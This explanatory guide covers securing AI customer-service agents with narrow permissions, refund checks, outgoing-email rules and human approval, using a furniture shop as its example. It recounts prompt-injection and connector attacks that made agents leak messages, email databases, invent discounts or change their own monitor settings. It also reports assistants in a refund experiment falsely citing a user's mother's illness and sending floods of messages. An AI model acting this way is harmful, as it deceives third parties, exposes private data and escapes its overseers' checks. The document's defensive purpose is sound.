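Drift is an AI chatbot that companies connect to their customer databases. A break-in at its owner, Salesloft, began with a GitHub account that the attacker could access from March to June 2025. The Record's *Salesloft* reports that the attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens customers had given Drift for their other systems.

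*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases between 8 and 18 August. The attacker searched the data for passwords and access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google knew of at least 700 victims.

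The attacker didn't have to mislead the chatbot, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the breach that August. The victims' only part in it was connecting a product whose vendor lost control of their credentials.

Narrow scopes helped some of the affected companies. The attacker also used stolen tokens to read email at a few companies that used Google Workspace, but could reach only the accounts those companies had connected to Drift. If a shop connects only its support address, someone who steals that token can read customer correspondence but not the accountant's mail.

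A limit on how many records could be retrieved would also have slowed the theft. In one query, the attacker asked for up to 10,000 customer cases. Suppose the shop's system gives its agent one record per lookup, with an illustrative limit of 500 lookups a day, which is ample for 200 emails. A thief would need 80 days to copy all 40,000 records. In the 12 days between the first Drift thefts and the revocation, the thief could have copied at most 6,000.

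The owner usually has to revoke a token in the system that issued it, such as the mail or payment provider. Cancelling a chatbot subscription may leave its token working. Before an emergency, the owner should find the right page for each connection, revoke a test token and check that the next lookup fails. Because the attackers searched for passwords, the shop also has reason to keep passwords out of support tickets and customer notes, where every connected product can read them.

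### BodySnatcher: one key for every customer

The Drift attacker had to steal keys that belonged to individual companies, but the BodySnatcher flaw involved a single key that ServiceNow had given to all its customers. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello also discovered this flaw, and the company explains how an outsider could have used it.

Outside chat programs identified themselves to ServiceNow's software with the shared key. Anyone who had the key could give a user's email address, and the software would treat the messages that followed as coming from that user, without requiring a password or a second login step. Impersonating a user achieved little by itself, but ServiceNow had also installed an AI agent that could create records in any table. In a test, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full administrator rights.

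AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later and also removed the agent. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far, a large claim from the company that found it. In the more restrained official description, an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't* stresses that this was a repaired flaw, and the vulnerability database GCVE lists no exploitation.

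GCVE classes the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which MITRE, the organisation that maintains this classification, also calls "excessive agency". The faulty login let a stranger in, but they could create an administrator account only because a default agent had far more power than most customers needed.

Costello warns that when such a flaw appears, an attacker can use every agent a company has, including unused ones. The shop should delete an agent, its account and its keys after a trial. It should also ask each vendor whether every customer has a different key, and what besides an email address proves who is writing.

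### What a connector adds

A connector puts another party's software between the agent and the shop's data. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connectors. The agency's main finding was that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed (NSA, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026).

Login is optional in MCP. Many connectors have no login, and those that have one often don't separate permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. The standard also leaves developers to decide when a token expires and how to revoke it. Products that advertise MCP support can therefore have anything from narrow, short-lived access to unrestricted, permanent access.

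The NSA warns that a connector can often gain new capabilities or access after a user has approved it, without new approval. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious connector to an agent that also had a trusted connector for WhatsApp. The malicious connector showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The model read the harmful description as part of its context and used the WhatsApp connector, which was working as intended, to leak the user's messages.

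If an attacker's connector offers a tool with a similar name to one from a legitimate connector, some software can't reliably tell the two apart and may run the attacker's tool instead. For example, a furniture shop with two tools called "search orders" could send customers' details to the wrong company.

The NSA wrote its paper for organisations with high-stakes systems. Some of its recommendations, such as adding cryptographic signatures to messages, are too difficult for a firm of 15 people, but such a firm can follow others with only a spreadsheet, as long as it does so consistently.

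1. To approve a connector, the owner checks who publishes it, whether anyone still maintains it, which tools it contains and what access it requests. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, no longer have active maintenance. A connector from the company that runs the connected system is usually preferable, because that company already has the data.
2. To pin a connector, the owner fixes the approved version so that it can't change unnoticed. This works for software on the shop's own computers. A vendor can change a connector on its own servers at any time, so the owner can only save the approved list of tools and descriptions and compare it with the current one, or choose a product that blocks the connector when the list changes.
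3. The owner records each connector's version, access and purpose in an inventory. The NSA recommends this so that an organisation can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.
4. To remove a connector, the owner disconnects it from the agent, revokes its token in the connected system and deletes its account there.

A pinned connector doesn't receive security fixes, so the owner has to review and install updates regularly. The NSA describes a flaw in a widely used tool for testing MCP servers that let attackers run their own code until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version and forgotten about it would have stayed exposed. Comparing descriptions can miss a harmful change, because a connector can start copying data elsewhere while its description stays the same.

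### Outbound allowlists

An outbound allowlist is a list of the only destinations an agent's software may contact. It is safer than a blocklist, which bans specific destinations, because an attacker can get around a blocklist by registering a new address. The NSA recommends routing a connector's outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, a program that permits only specified addresses and kinds of request.

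The furniture shop's agent needs to reach only the order system, the mail provider, the payment provider and the courier's tracking page. The model shouldn't compose web addresses, since even a permitted one can carry data out. Ordinary software can instead take the tracking number from the order and add it to the courier's fixed address.

Once the list of permitted services includes the mail provider, the agent can email any address, so the shop also has to restrict replies to the verified sender. File-sharing services pose a similar risk. If the shop permits one because it stores product photos there, an attacker may be able to make the agent upload customer data to another account on the same service.

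An allowlist also needs maintenance. Noma was able to buy an expired domain that Salesforce's software still trusted. Even a current allowlist does not prevent harm within the systems it permits. At PocketOS, the deletion command went to the company's own hosting provider, which an agent that manages hosting would need on its allowlist.

Most small firms use agents that run on a vendor's servers. The firms can't install a proxy there, so they have to rely on the vendor's list of permitted domains.

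### The shop's permission table

The table gives a cautious starting point for an agent that drafts replies at the furniture shop. "Draft" means that the agent prepares something that takes effect only after an employee or a fixed program accepts it.

| System | May read | May draft | May change | May never touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The support mailbox | Replies to the verified sender | Labels | Staff mailboxes, forwarding rules |
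| Orders | The sender's own recent orders | Cancellations, address changes | Nothing | Prices, stock, bulk exports |
| Customer records | The sender's name and past contacts | Notes in fixed fields | Nothing | Other customers, merging, deletion |
| Payments | The status of a payment or refund | Refunds to the original card | Nothing | Payouts, bank details, new keys |
| Courier | Tracking status | Damage claims | Nothing | Account settings, saved addresses |
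| Shared files | The returns policy and product guide | Nothing | Nothing | Payroll, contracts, passwords |

Permissions in common email products only partly limit what an agent can do. In Microsoft 365, the permission to read and edit mail is separate from the permission to send it, so an agent with only the first can save drafts and delete mail but can't send anything. Gmail's permission for creating drafts also covers sending, so the connector has to prevent sending by not including a tool for it.

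Shopify has separate permissions for reading and changing orders, and an app with ordinary read access sees only the last 60 days of orders. The payment company Stripe lets a business create restricted keys with no access, read access or write access to each type of record. The shop can therefore give its agent a key that reads payments and give a different key to the program that issues approved refunds. Vendors revise these options, so the owner should rely on the list on the approval screen, not an old guide.

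Permission settings usually apply to a whole type of record, so they can let an agent read orders but can seldom limit it to the orders of the customer who sent the message. That limit has to come from a lookup tool that fixes the customer's identity outside the model. A key that can issue a $5 refund can generally also issue a $5,000 one, so a cap requires a check on each refund before it runs.

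If a product offers only full access or none, the owner can connect the agent to a copy of the data instead. For example, the order system could export order numbers, products and delivery dates to a separate table every night, and the agent could have read access to that table alone. The agent's answers would be up to a day out of date, which is fine for most questions about delivery dates but not for a customer who changed an address that morning.

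### Permissions that change with the task

A fixed permission table gives the agent the same access for every email, although answering a delivery question requires less access than handling a damage claim. *Progent* (2025) describes software that narrows access further by checking each tool call against a set of rules and allowing only the calls they permit. A developer adds the software by wrapping it around the agent's existing tools.

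*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes rules that can allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, specify what happens after a refusal, and change as the task proceeds. A language model can write these rules for each request. If a customer asks where order 48213 is, the rules might allow only one lookup of that order and one draft reply.

According to the same paper, Progent controls only tool calls, so an injection can still make the agent write something false. Its guarantees also depend on the rules being correct and complete, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

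Letting a model update the rules brings back part of the original problem. Under Progent's instructions, the model considers whether the result of a tool call makes it necessary to change the restrictions. If that result is an attacker's gift message saying that the order can't proceed without an email to a certain address, the model may permit the email. The shop could avoid this by letting updates only remove permissions, but then the agent couldn't handle a legitimate step that nobody had foreseen.

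Narrower access doesn't always make an agent less useful. The ownership check in the August 2026 test didn't hinder honest customers, because none of them needed to see a stranger's order. Restrictions do make an agent less useful when they block access that ordinary work requires. For example, if the furniture shop's agent couldn't see orders older than 60 days, it would struggle to help a customer who wrote about a two-year guarantee.

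Before the agent goes live, the owner can measure how much extra work its narrow permissions create for staff by running it on a copy of last week's 1,400 emails, with sending and refunds switched off. If, for example, the agent couldn't finish 84 of them because it lacked access, that would leave 12 a day for an employee to handle, which would take 36 minutes a day at three minutes each. The same trial should include some forbidden requests to confirm that the systems refuse them.

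Some security people think the emphasis on restriction is misplaced. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that reducing its agency makes it less capable and less secure. That may be a reasonable argument for an agent that maintains software, but it has little force for one that answers questions about sofas, because the shop doesn't need that agent to repair anything.

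If permissions are too tight in a small firm, an employee who is tired of failed requests may give the agent an administrator's key, because that is quicker than working out the one permission it lacks. The trial helps to prevent this. If 50 of the 84 failures are address changes before dispatch, the owner can add a tool that changes the delivery address of an unshipped order, without giving the agent access to the rest of the order system.

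## Checking an action before it runs

A hijacked agent can misuse even a narrow tool. If the tool can only change the delivery address of unshipped orders, the agent can still use it to send a customer's sofa to a thief. Action validation means checking a proposed action against fixed rules and trusted records, outside the model, before the action runs. The furniture shop's permission table lets the agent draft a refund but not pay it, so a small program can use such rules to approve or reject each draft.

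Suppose an injected email makes the agent propose a $900 refund for the side table that cost $180. (All figures about the shop in this section are illustrative.) Permissions determine which tools the agent has, and they allow the proposal because refunds are part of its job. An output filter inspects text, and the text here is just a polite reply saying the refund is on its way. An employee approving the refund would catch the error by looking up the price, but might click "accept" without looking. A validation program looks up the price every time and would block this refund because it exceeds the price.

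Products often lack this kind of check. The security researcher Sharbat got a customer-service agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio to email the contents of a customer database. In SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, Sharbat describes filters on an agent's input and output but "no filter between the LLM and its tools".

### Facts the model cannot write

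A hijacked agent can falsely report that a customer is verified, so the program checking its actions must get that information from another source. *ActGov* (2026) describes a design in which the model chooses its next action based on the whole conversation, but a monitor allows or denies that action using only structured records and a set of policies.

For the shop, the trusted facts are the price and payment in the order system and the customer ID that the login or mail check fixed for the session. The email and a note the agent wrote in the customer record last month are not trusted.

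The agent must also be unable to change the rules. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a case in the code editor VS Code where text in a source file makes the agent change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. One fix is to prevent the agent from changing the settings. The shop would have the same flaw if it stored its refund limit in a shared spreadsheet that the agent can edit.

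### The shop's refund check

```
check_refund(order_number, amount, verified_customer):
    order = find order_number in the order system

    if order does not exist                       -> refuse
    if order.customer is not verified_customer    -> refuse
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.amount_paid  -> refuse
    if order has an earlier refund attempt        -> hold for an employee
    if amount > $100                              -> hold for an employee
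    if last_24_hours_total + amount > $500        -> hold for an employee

    record the attempt and add amount to the 24-hour total
    refund amount to order.original_payment
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. It can't choose where the money goes, because the program takes the original payment method from the order. The program also keeps the payment key, because an agent with its own key could skip the check. If the order system doesn't respond, the program puts the refund on hold.

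The rule of one refund per order prevents repeated refunds, which the rule about the original card doesn't. With only the original-card rule, the agent could refund the same $60 lamp again and again, unless the payment provider refused. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* points out a similar gap in a list of approved payees, which stops payments to an attacker's account but not a second payment to a company on the list. The drawback of allowing one refund per order is that a customer who reports two damaged items from the same order, a week apart, has to wait for an employee the second time.

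The program counts an attempt before it pays, and the attempt still counts if the payment fails. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) applies the same rule to usage limits. A payment request can time out after the provider has paid, and a retry would then pay twice. The proofs in *Agenra* also assume that the system handles one call at a time. The shop's program must also handle one call at a time, because it could otherwise check two simultaneous $80 refunds against the same $420 total and approve both, bringing the total to $580.

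To estimate the largest possible loss, suppose the payment provider can still refund 3,000 past orders that average $250. Without the check, a fully hijacked agent could refund all of them in a day, which would cost $750,000, or the most the account could cover if that is less. With the check, the agent can pay out at most $500 in any 24 hours. The limit applies to any 24 hours because, if the total reset at midnight, an attacker could take $500 just before and another $500 just after. With this limit, a hijack that starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed until Tuesday morning could cost $2,000.

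### What checks did for an airline agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested checks of this kind on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbade it. In 78% of the agent's failures, no tool reported an error, so the task looked finished even though the booking record was wrong.

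The team added four checks that read the records before the agent changes anything. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them.

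Most of the improvement came from one rule about cancellations, which blocked 161 proposals, all correctly. The baggage rule was right in only two of 42 cases. Refusals didn't always help the agent. In one task, it kept getting the same refusal and didn't find a permitted solution. The checks brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes.

The evidence for the newer GPT-5.2 is weaker. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that experiment only once. Both models are now old, so a current one may gain less. But the cancellation rule will still block the same forbidden change however persuasive the customer is, which a better model can't guarantee.

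The baggage rule shows why the shop should test the refund check before relying on it. The shop can run the check for a month without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with those of the employee who handles refunds. In the experiment, a change went ahead if a check crashed, which is unsuitable for a shop.

### Languages for writing the rules

Larger organisations may prefer to write such rules in a policy language, a small language for stating which actions are allowed under which conditions. Progent's rules for tool calls are one example. In Agenra, a rule can allow an agent to send a report only once, only to the address found in a designated directory, and only after an approved step has removed the private fields.

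These languages can also help people revise rules. Revision is tricky because loosening one rule can block work that was allowed before. In an example from Agenra, adapted here to the shop, the agent may send one replacement chair and one replacement table, and the program checks the chair allowance first. The owner then widens the chair allowance to cover either item. If the agent now replaces the table first, that uses up the widened allowance and the agent can no longer replace the chair, though it could replace the table a second time. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built checks for such revisions and tested them on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checks approved all 21 that kept existing work possible and none of the 30 that did not.

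*NOMOS* (2026) aims to automatically turn a company's written policy into checks, and describes related projects that use the policy language Cedar or a mathematical solver. None of these systems can check whether the policy itself is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and Agenra can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

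A firm of 15 people can manage with the few lines above, built from filter blocks in a workflow tool, but it should still test them as *ToolGuardian* recommends. The owner can keep a list of forbidden proposals, such as a stranger's order, a second refund or an amount of $101, and run them after every change. To check the list itself, the owner can remove a rule in a test copy and see whether a forbidden proposal gets through.

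### Outgoing email

A fully hijacked agent that can email anyone could send 40,000 customers a false payment request from the shop's real address, or send their records to an outsider. The shop can check each message before it goes out.

| Part of the email | The shop's rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Only the verified customer's address, with no copies to anyone else | The text can still mislead that customer |
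| Attachments | Only files from a folder of approved documents | The customer gets the wrong form |
| Links | The program removes links written by the model and adds the shop's own | The text can tell the customer to search for a site |
| Volume | One reply per incoming email and 300 a day in total | A flood of messages uses up the limit and delays genuine customers |

With these rules, a fully hijacked agent can send at most 300 messages a day, and only to people who have written to the shop. If the agent can look up only the orders of the customer who wrote in, those messages can't contain anyone else's data.

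The recipient rule is probably the most valuable of the four. Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent that handled personal data in its owner's emails and complied when someone asked it to "forward" the data instead of "share" it. A fixed recipient rule applies equally to both requests. Dartmouth College's *Email Tool* describes a very strict version, in which the college's chat system can email only the person who is logged in.

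Only some parts of a message can be checked this way. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares recipients, accounts and file references with a list built from earlier harmless runs, but leaves out message bodies and web addresses because they change every time. The shop's program therefore inserts its own links instead of checking the ones the model writes.

### Chatbots that wrote to strangers

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) uses De Ceukelaire's research to show what happens when nobody checks the recipient. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a company through which businesses reward people for reporting security flaws. The research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

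Many website chatbots offer to email the visitor a transcript of the conversation. One of them also accepted messages by email and trusted a forged sender address, so De Ceukelaire could make it send a phishing message to someone else from the company's support address. Heaton explains the research to small firms in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (2026) and points out that even a chatbot with no injection problem can be misused this way if nothing verifies who is asking.

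In other tests, an agent looked up one person's account and sent the answer to another person. The shop's rule prevents this by taking the address from the customer record and allowing no copies to anyone else. In another example from the article, an attacker puts a forged staff approval in an email thread, and the agent issues a $4,200 refund. The shop's program would hold that refund because of its size, and it never looks for approvals in an email.

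Even when a message's sender is verified correctly, an attacker can have influenced its content, as with an automatic out-of-office reply from the customer's mailbox. If such a reply led to a refund at the shop, the attacker would gain nothing, because the money would go back to the customer's own card.

The vendor Chat Thing warns in *Connect an email inbox to your bot* that anyone who can chat with a public bot can ask it to read or send email from the connected account. An owner who misses this warning could connect the support inbox to a website chatbot and give every visitor access to the inbox.

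### Promises in a reply

An email can cost a business money even if the refund check works. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after buying a ticket, although no such policy existed. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02.

A British online shop had a similar dispute, according to Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*. The shop's chatbot could only answer questions. After about an hour of flattery and talk about percentages, a customer got it to invent a code for 80% off, then placed an order worth about £8,000. The owner cancelled the order, although the customer had threatened to sue.

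The furniture shop can insert prices, discounts and refund amounts from the order system instead of letting the model write them. If the model's own text contains a percentage or a sum of money, the program sends the draft to an employee. This rule is a crude output filter because it misses promises such as "a free sofa", which contain no number.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can send a harmful email because it is trying to help. *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (Vals AI, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Matilda Glynn-Henley tested six AI assistants. A simulated user wanted a £350 refund for a cancelled train but had missed the 28-day deadline by a week. She told her assistant to try everything, added "I don't care what it takes", and was then unavailable. The assistants could read the real web, but a language model played everyone they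 wrote to, so no message reached a real organisation.

Claude Fable 5.1 found an email from the user's unwell mother in the user's inbox. It told five organisations about the illness (the train company, the ticket seller, the bank and two ombudsmen) and falsely gave it as the reason the claim was late. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve weeks. None of the six agents got the money back.

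Glynn-Henley ran each model only once, in one scenario, as TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* stresses, so the results can't show which model is safer. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) adds that the runs differed in length and that the system prompted agents to continue, which may have made them more persistent. The user's instruction was also unusually reckless, but nobody attacked the agents.

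The email rules would have stopped some of this behaviour. The rule of one reply per incoming email would have slowed Grok, and a recipient list would have stopped it from emailing politicians. But the five organisations that learned of the illness were all sensible to contact about a train refund, so a recipient list would probably have included them. The disclosure was in the body of the message, which can't be assessed with fixed rules.

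The furniture shop's agent could make the same mistake in a damage claim. A customer might write that she needs her new bed quickly because of an operation, and the agent might pass this on to the courier to speed up the claim. The shop can prevent this by sending claims through a form with fields only for the tracking number, the type of damage and a photo.

### A second model as checker

Some systems have each action reviewed by another language model, which can read free text. It might flag a letter to a bank that inappropriately mentions a mother's illness, or an action that would give away one of the shop's sofas.

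The main weakness of having a second model check an action is that whatever misled the first model may also mislead the second. If both read the customer's email, an attacker can write it to deceive both. Adaptive attackers defeated the MELON defence, which compares two runs of one model. Two models can also overlook the same things without any attacker. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that criticism by a different model worked 2.3 times worse than a model's audit of its own work, and attributes this to the models' similar safety training. This is evidence against assuming that a different vendor's model is an independent check, though one result doesn't show that a second opinion is generally worse than none.

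*ToolGuardian* found more encouraging results with a model that received structured facts, an explicit policy and a fixed answer format instead of raw material to interpret. This suggests giving the shop's reviewing model the draft reply, the order and the returns policy, but not the customer's email. An attacker may still influence the reviewing model through the draft, but with less control over the wording.

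*NOMOS* measured a model-based checker that made simulations take 74% longer on average and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 airline conversations, while fixed rules needed none and took microseconds. These differences matter less for a small shop. A shop that answers 200 emails a day can afford a few hundred more calls, and customers won't notice a few seconds' delay in an email. The better reason to prefer fixed rules is that the owner can test them completely. The model-based checker should therefore run after the rules and only be able to hold an action, never to release one that the rules have stopped.

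### A believable lie about a lamp

A customer falsely reports that an $80 lamp arrived broken and attaches an AI-generated photo. The program pays because the order is genuine, the amount is right, and nobody has refunded it before. Schneier's *Using AI-Generated Images to Get Refunds* discusses this trick.

The airline agents' checks stopped a false claim because the booking record contradicted it, but the shop has no record of the lamp's condition. Its check can only limit the loss to the price of one lamp. That may be good enough. If the program pays three refunds a day averaging $60, and one in 20 is fraudulent, the shop loses about $9 a day. An employee might need 15 minutes a day to review all three refunds, and couldn't inspect the items either.

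### Many small refunds

Suppose a fraudster uses ten customer accounts a day, each to report damage to a different $40 item. The refunds total $400 a day, which is below the daily limit, and all of them pass. Over a year, the shop would lose $146,000. A daily limit that protects the shop on its worst day can still be far too high if someone uses most of it every day.

Limits over longer periods would reduce the possible loss. If genuine automatic refunds come to about $180 a day, or $1,260 a week, the owner could add a weekly limit of $1,500. The most the program could pay out in a year would then fall from $182,500 to $78,000. A limit of two automatic refunds per customer and per delivery address every three months would force the fraudster to keep finding new addresses. An attacker could also use up the weekly limit on purpose, but honest customers would then only have to wait for an employee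 to handle their refunds.

The strictest refund limit isn't necessarily the most profitable. Market Business News' *Letting shoppers keep an item for a partial refund lifted later spending* describes an experiment with 853,521 customers of an online marketplace, which offered some of them automatically assessed partial refunds without requiring a return. Refund payouts rose, and customers later made more return requests, some in patterns that suggested opportunism. But they also bought more, and net transaction value rose by $4.41 per customer over 90 days. Net transaction value isn't profit, and one of the researchers worked for the company involved. Still, a furniture shop, whose items are expensive to ship back, may lose less money to some refund abuse than it would spend collecting every damaged item.

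### When no record settles the matter

In August 2026 a Delta Air Lines passenger asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, the assistant told her the return flight was still booked, but the refund record listed both flights. This is one passenger's account, and the cause is unclear.

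A check of ownership and payment would have passed that cancellation, because both flights belonged to the passenger and only she knew what she wanted. Before an action that is hard to reverse, the program can therefore show the customer exactly what will change, using text from the record rather than from the model, and wait for approval. It can also write the final confirmation from the record, so the customer learns what actually happened.

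Some decisions depend on judgment, not on a hidden fact. If a late delivery spoiled a customer's birthday party, no record shows whether the shop owes an apology, $50 or a new table. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check against the current records and the proposed action. The shop's program can cap a goodwill payment, but it has to hold the proposal for an employee to decide whether the payment is fair.

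## Human approval

Human approval is a rule that specified kinds of action must wait until a person approves them. For example, the furniture shop's refund program holds refunds above $100 until an employee approves them. The rule's value depends on the employee's judgment, and in experiments people approve many requests they should refuse.

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers weaker arrangements than human approval. An employee who watches an agent live can interrupt it, but the action goes ahead if nobody reacts in time. An employee who reads a sample of replies afterwards can correct the agent's instructions, but not the replies customers already have. A manager who is named as responsible for the agent may never see its actions. To find out which arrangement a product offers, the owner can ask what happens to a proposed refund when no employee is available. If the product requires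 human approval, the refund waits until someone approves it.

An "always allow" button isn't approval either. Whoever clicks it changes the agent's permissions, because later actions of the same kind no longer wait.

The argument for approval is that a person can stop a harmful action that the model and the fixed rules have let through. That works only if the person:

1. sees the action that will actually run;
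2. understands what it will do;
3. has time to check it;
4. is willing to refuse.

### What the approver sees and understands

An approval request can look harmless because the screen leaves out the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

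The team showed requests like this to 80 volunteers. Half the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
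| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is less certain, because after adjustment the data are also compatible with no difference. When the violation depended on several steps in sequence, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with the last screen and 7 of 30 with the full log. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

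Poor approval prompts have also contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a short set-up script looks routine, but whoever approves it allows everything in the script to run.

People who know a subject can still miss errors in a fluent draft. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics, 19 of the 20 doctors sent at least one reply with an error. The study was small, but the doctors' task closely resembles that of a shop employee checking draft replies to customers.

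### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests gradually stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that this makes agent security partly a matter of designing for people's limits. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent works. Asking about every sensitive action gives strong protection in theory, but it demands the most attention, and users become what the paper calls "OK-button machines". They did not run a user study, so evidence of how badly people perform must come from other research.

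Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The article's stronger evidence is a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

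The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But users report similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

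Harmful requests are also easier to miss when they are rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails in a simulated clerical job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The rate assumed earlier for the shop, one bad email in a thousand, would make bad replies ten times rarer than attacks were at the 1% rate. Better models and filters make this problem worse because they leave the approver fewer bad requests to practise on.

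The owner can measure whether employees check requests before approving them by occasionally planting a test request. It might ask for a $180 refund for damage to a table that the courier hasn't delivered yet. The program would be set never to pay this refund, even if an employee approves it. If employees approve most of the planted requests, the approval rule isn't protecting the shop.

### Willingness to refuse

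People approve some harmful requests because they seem helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked only 59.6% of those that went too far.

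Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant later asked for approval, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond its task. They blocked less than the people without rules, yet reported feeling just as much in control. "Ask" did not work as the cautious middle option it appears to be, though nothing real was at stake and Yan can't say why they approved so much.

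The shop should therefore forbid any action the agent never needs, rather than hold it for approval. No customer email requires the agent to delete a customer record, so nobody should ever be asked to approve a deletion.

People seem to refuse more often when they are asked to approve more than a single step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans are probably rejected for their quality, not their safety. At the shop, a single request to "refund $180 and cancel the replacement" would let an employee judge the whole outcome, which two separate requests wouldn't.

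### A hundred minutes or three

If an employee needs 30 seconds for each approval, approving all 200 replies would take 100 minutes a day. Approving only refunds over $100 would take three minutes a day if there are six of them. The shop's figures in this section are illustrative.

Going by the times that Hossain and colleagues measured, an employee can realistically review a request in thirty seconds if the screen shows good evidence. Reading only a short description could halve that time, but people who saw only the description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Thirty seconds is optimistic for a reply that needs editing. At the minute and a half allowed earlier for checking and sending a draft, 200 replies would take five hours.

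The six refunds are also easier to judge well because the employee gets far fewer than 50 requests in a session, and each refund is large enough to be worth checking.

But the smaller set leaves gaps:

- Refunds of $100 or less go out unseen, within the program's automatic limits.
- Nobody checks the wording of most replies. The agent could tell a customer that the guarantee has expired when it hasn't.
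- A change of delivery address isn't a refund, so a thief could redirect a $900 sofa without triggering the rule.
- If the agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, there is no proposed payment for anyone to approve.

The shop can close the third gap by also holding address changes and cancellations on orders above $100. With four of those a day, the total rises to five minutes. Approval can't close the last gap, because it applies only to actions the agent proposes. Someone has to read a few of the agent's refusals afterwards, and customers need an easy way to reach a person.

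### Which actions to hold

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The sorting depends on how much damage a wrong action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it reaches outside the business. Undoing an action that reaches outside may require someone else's cooperation.

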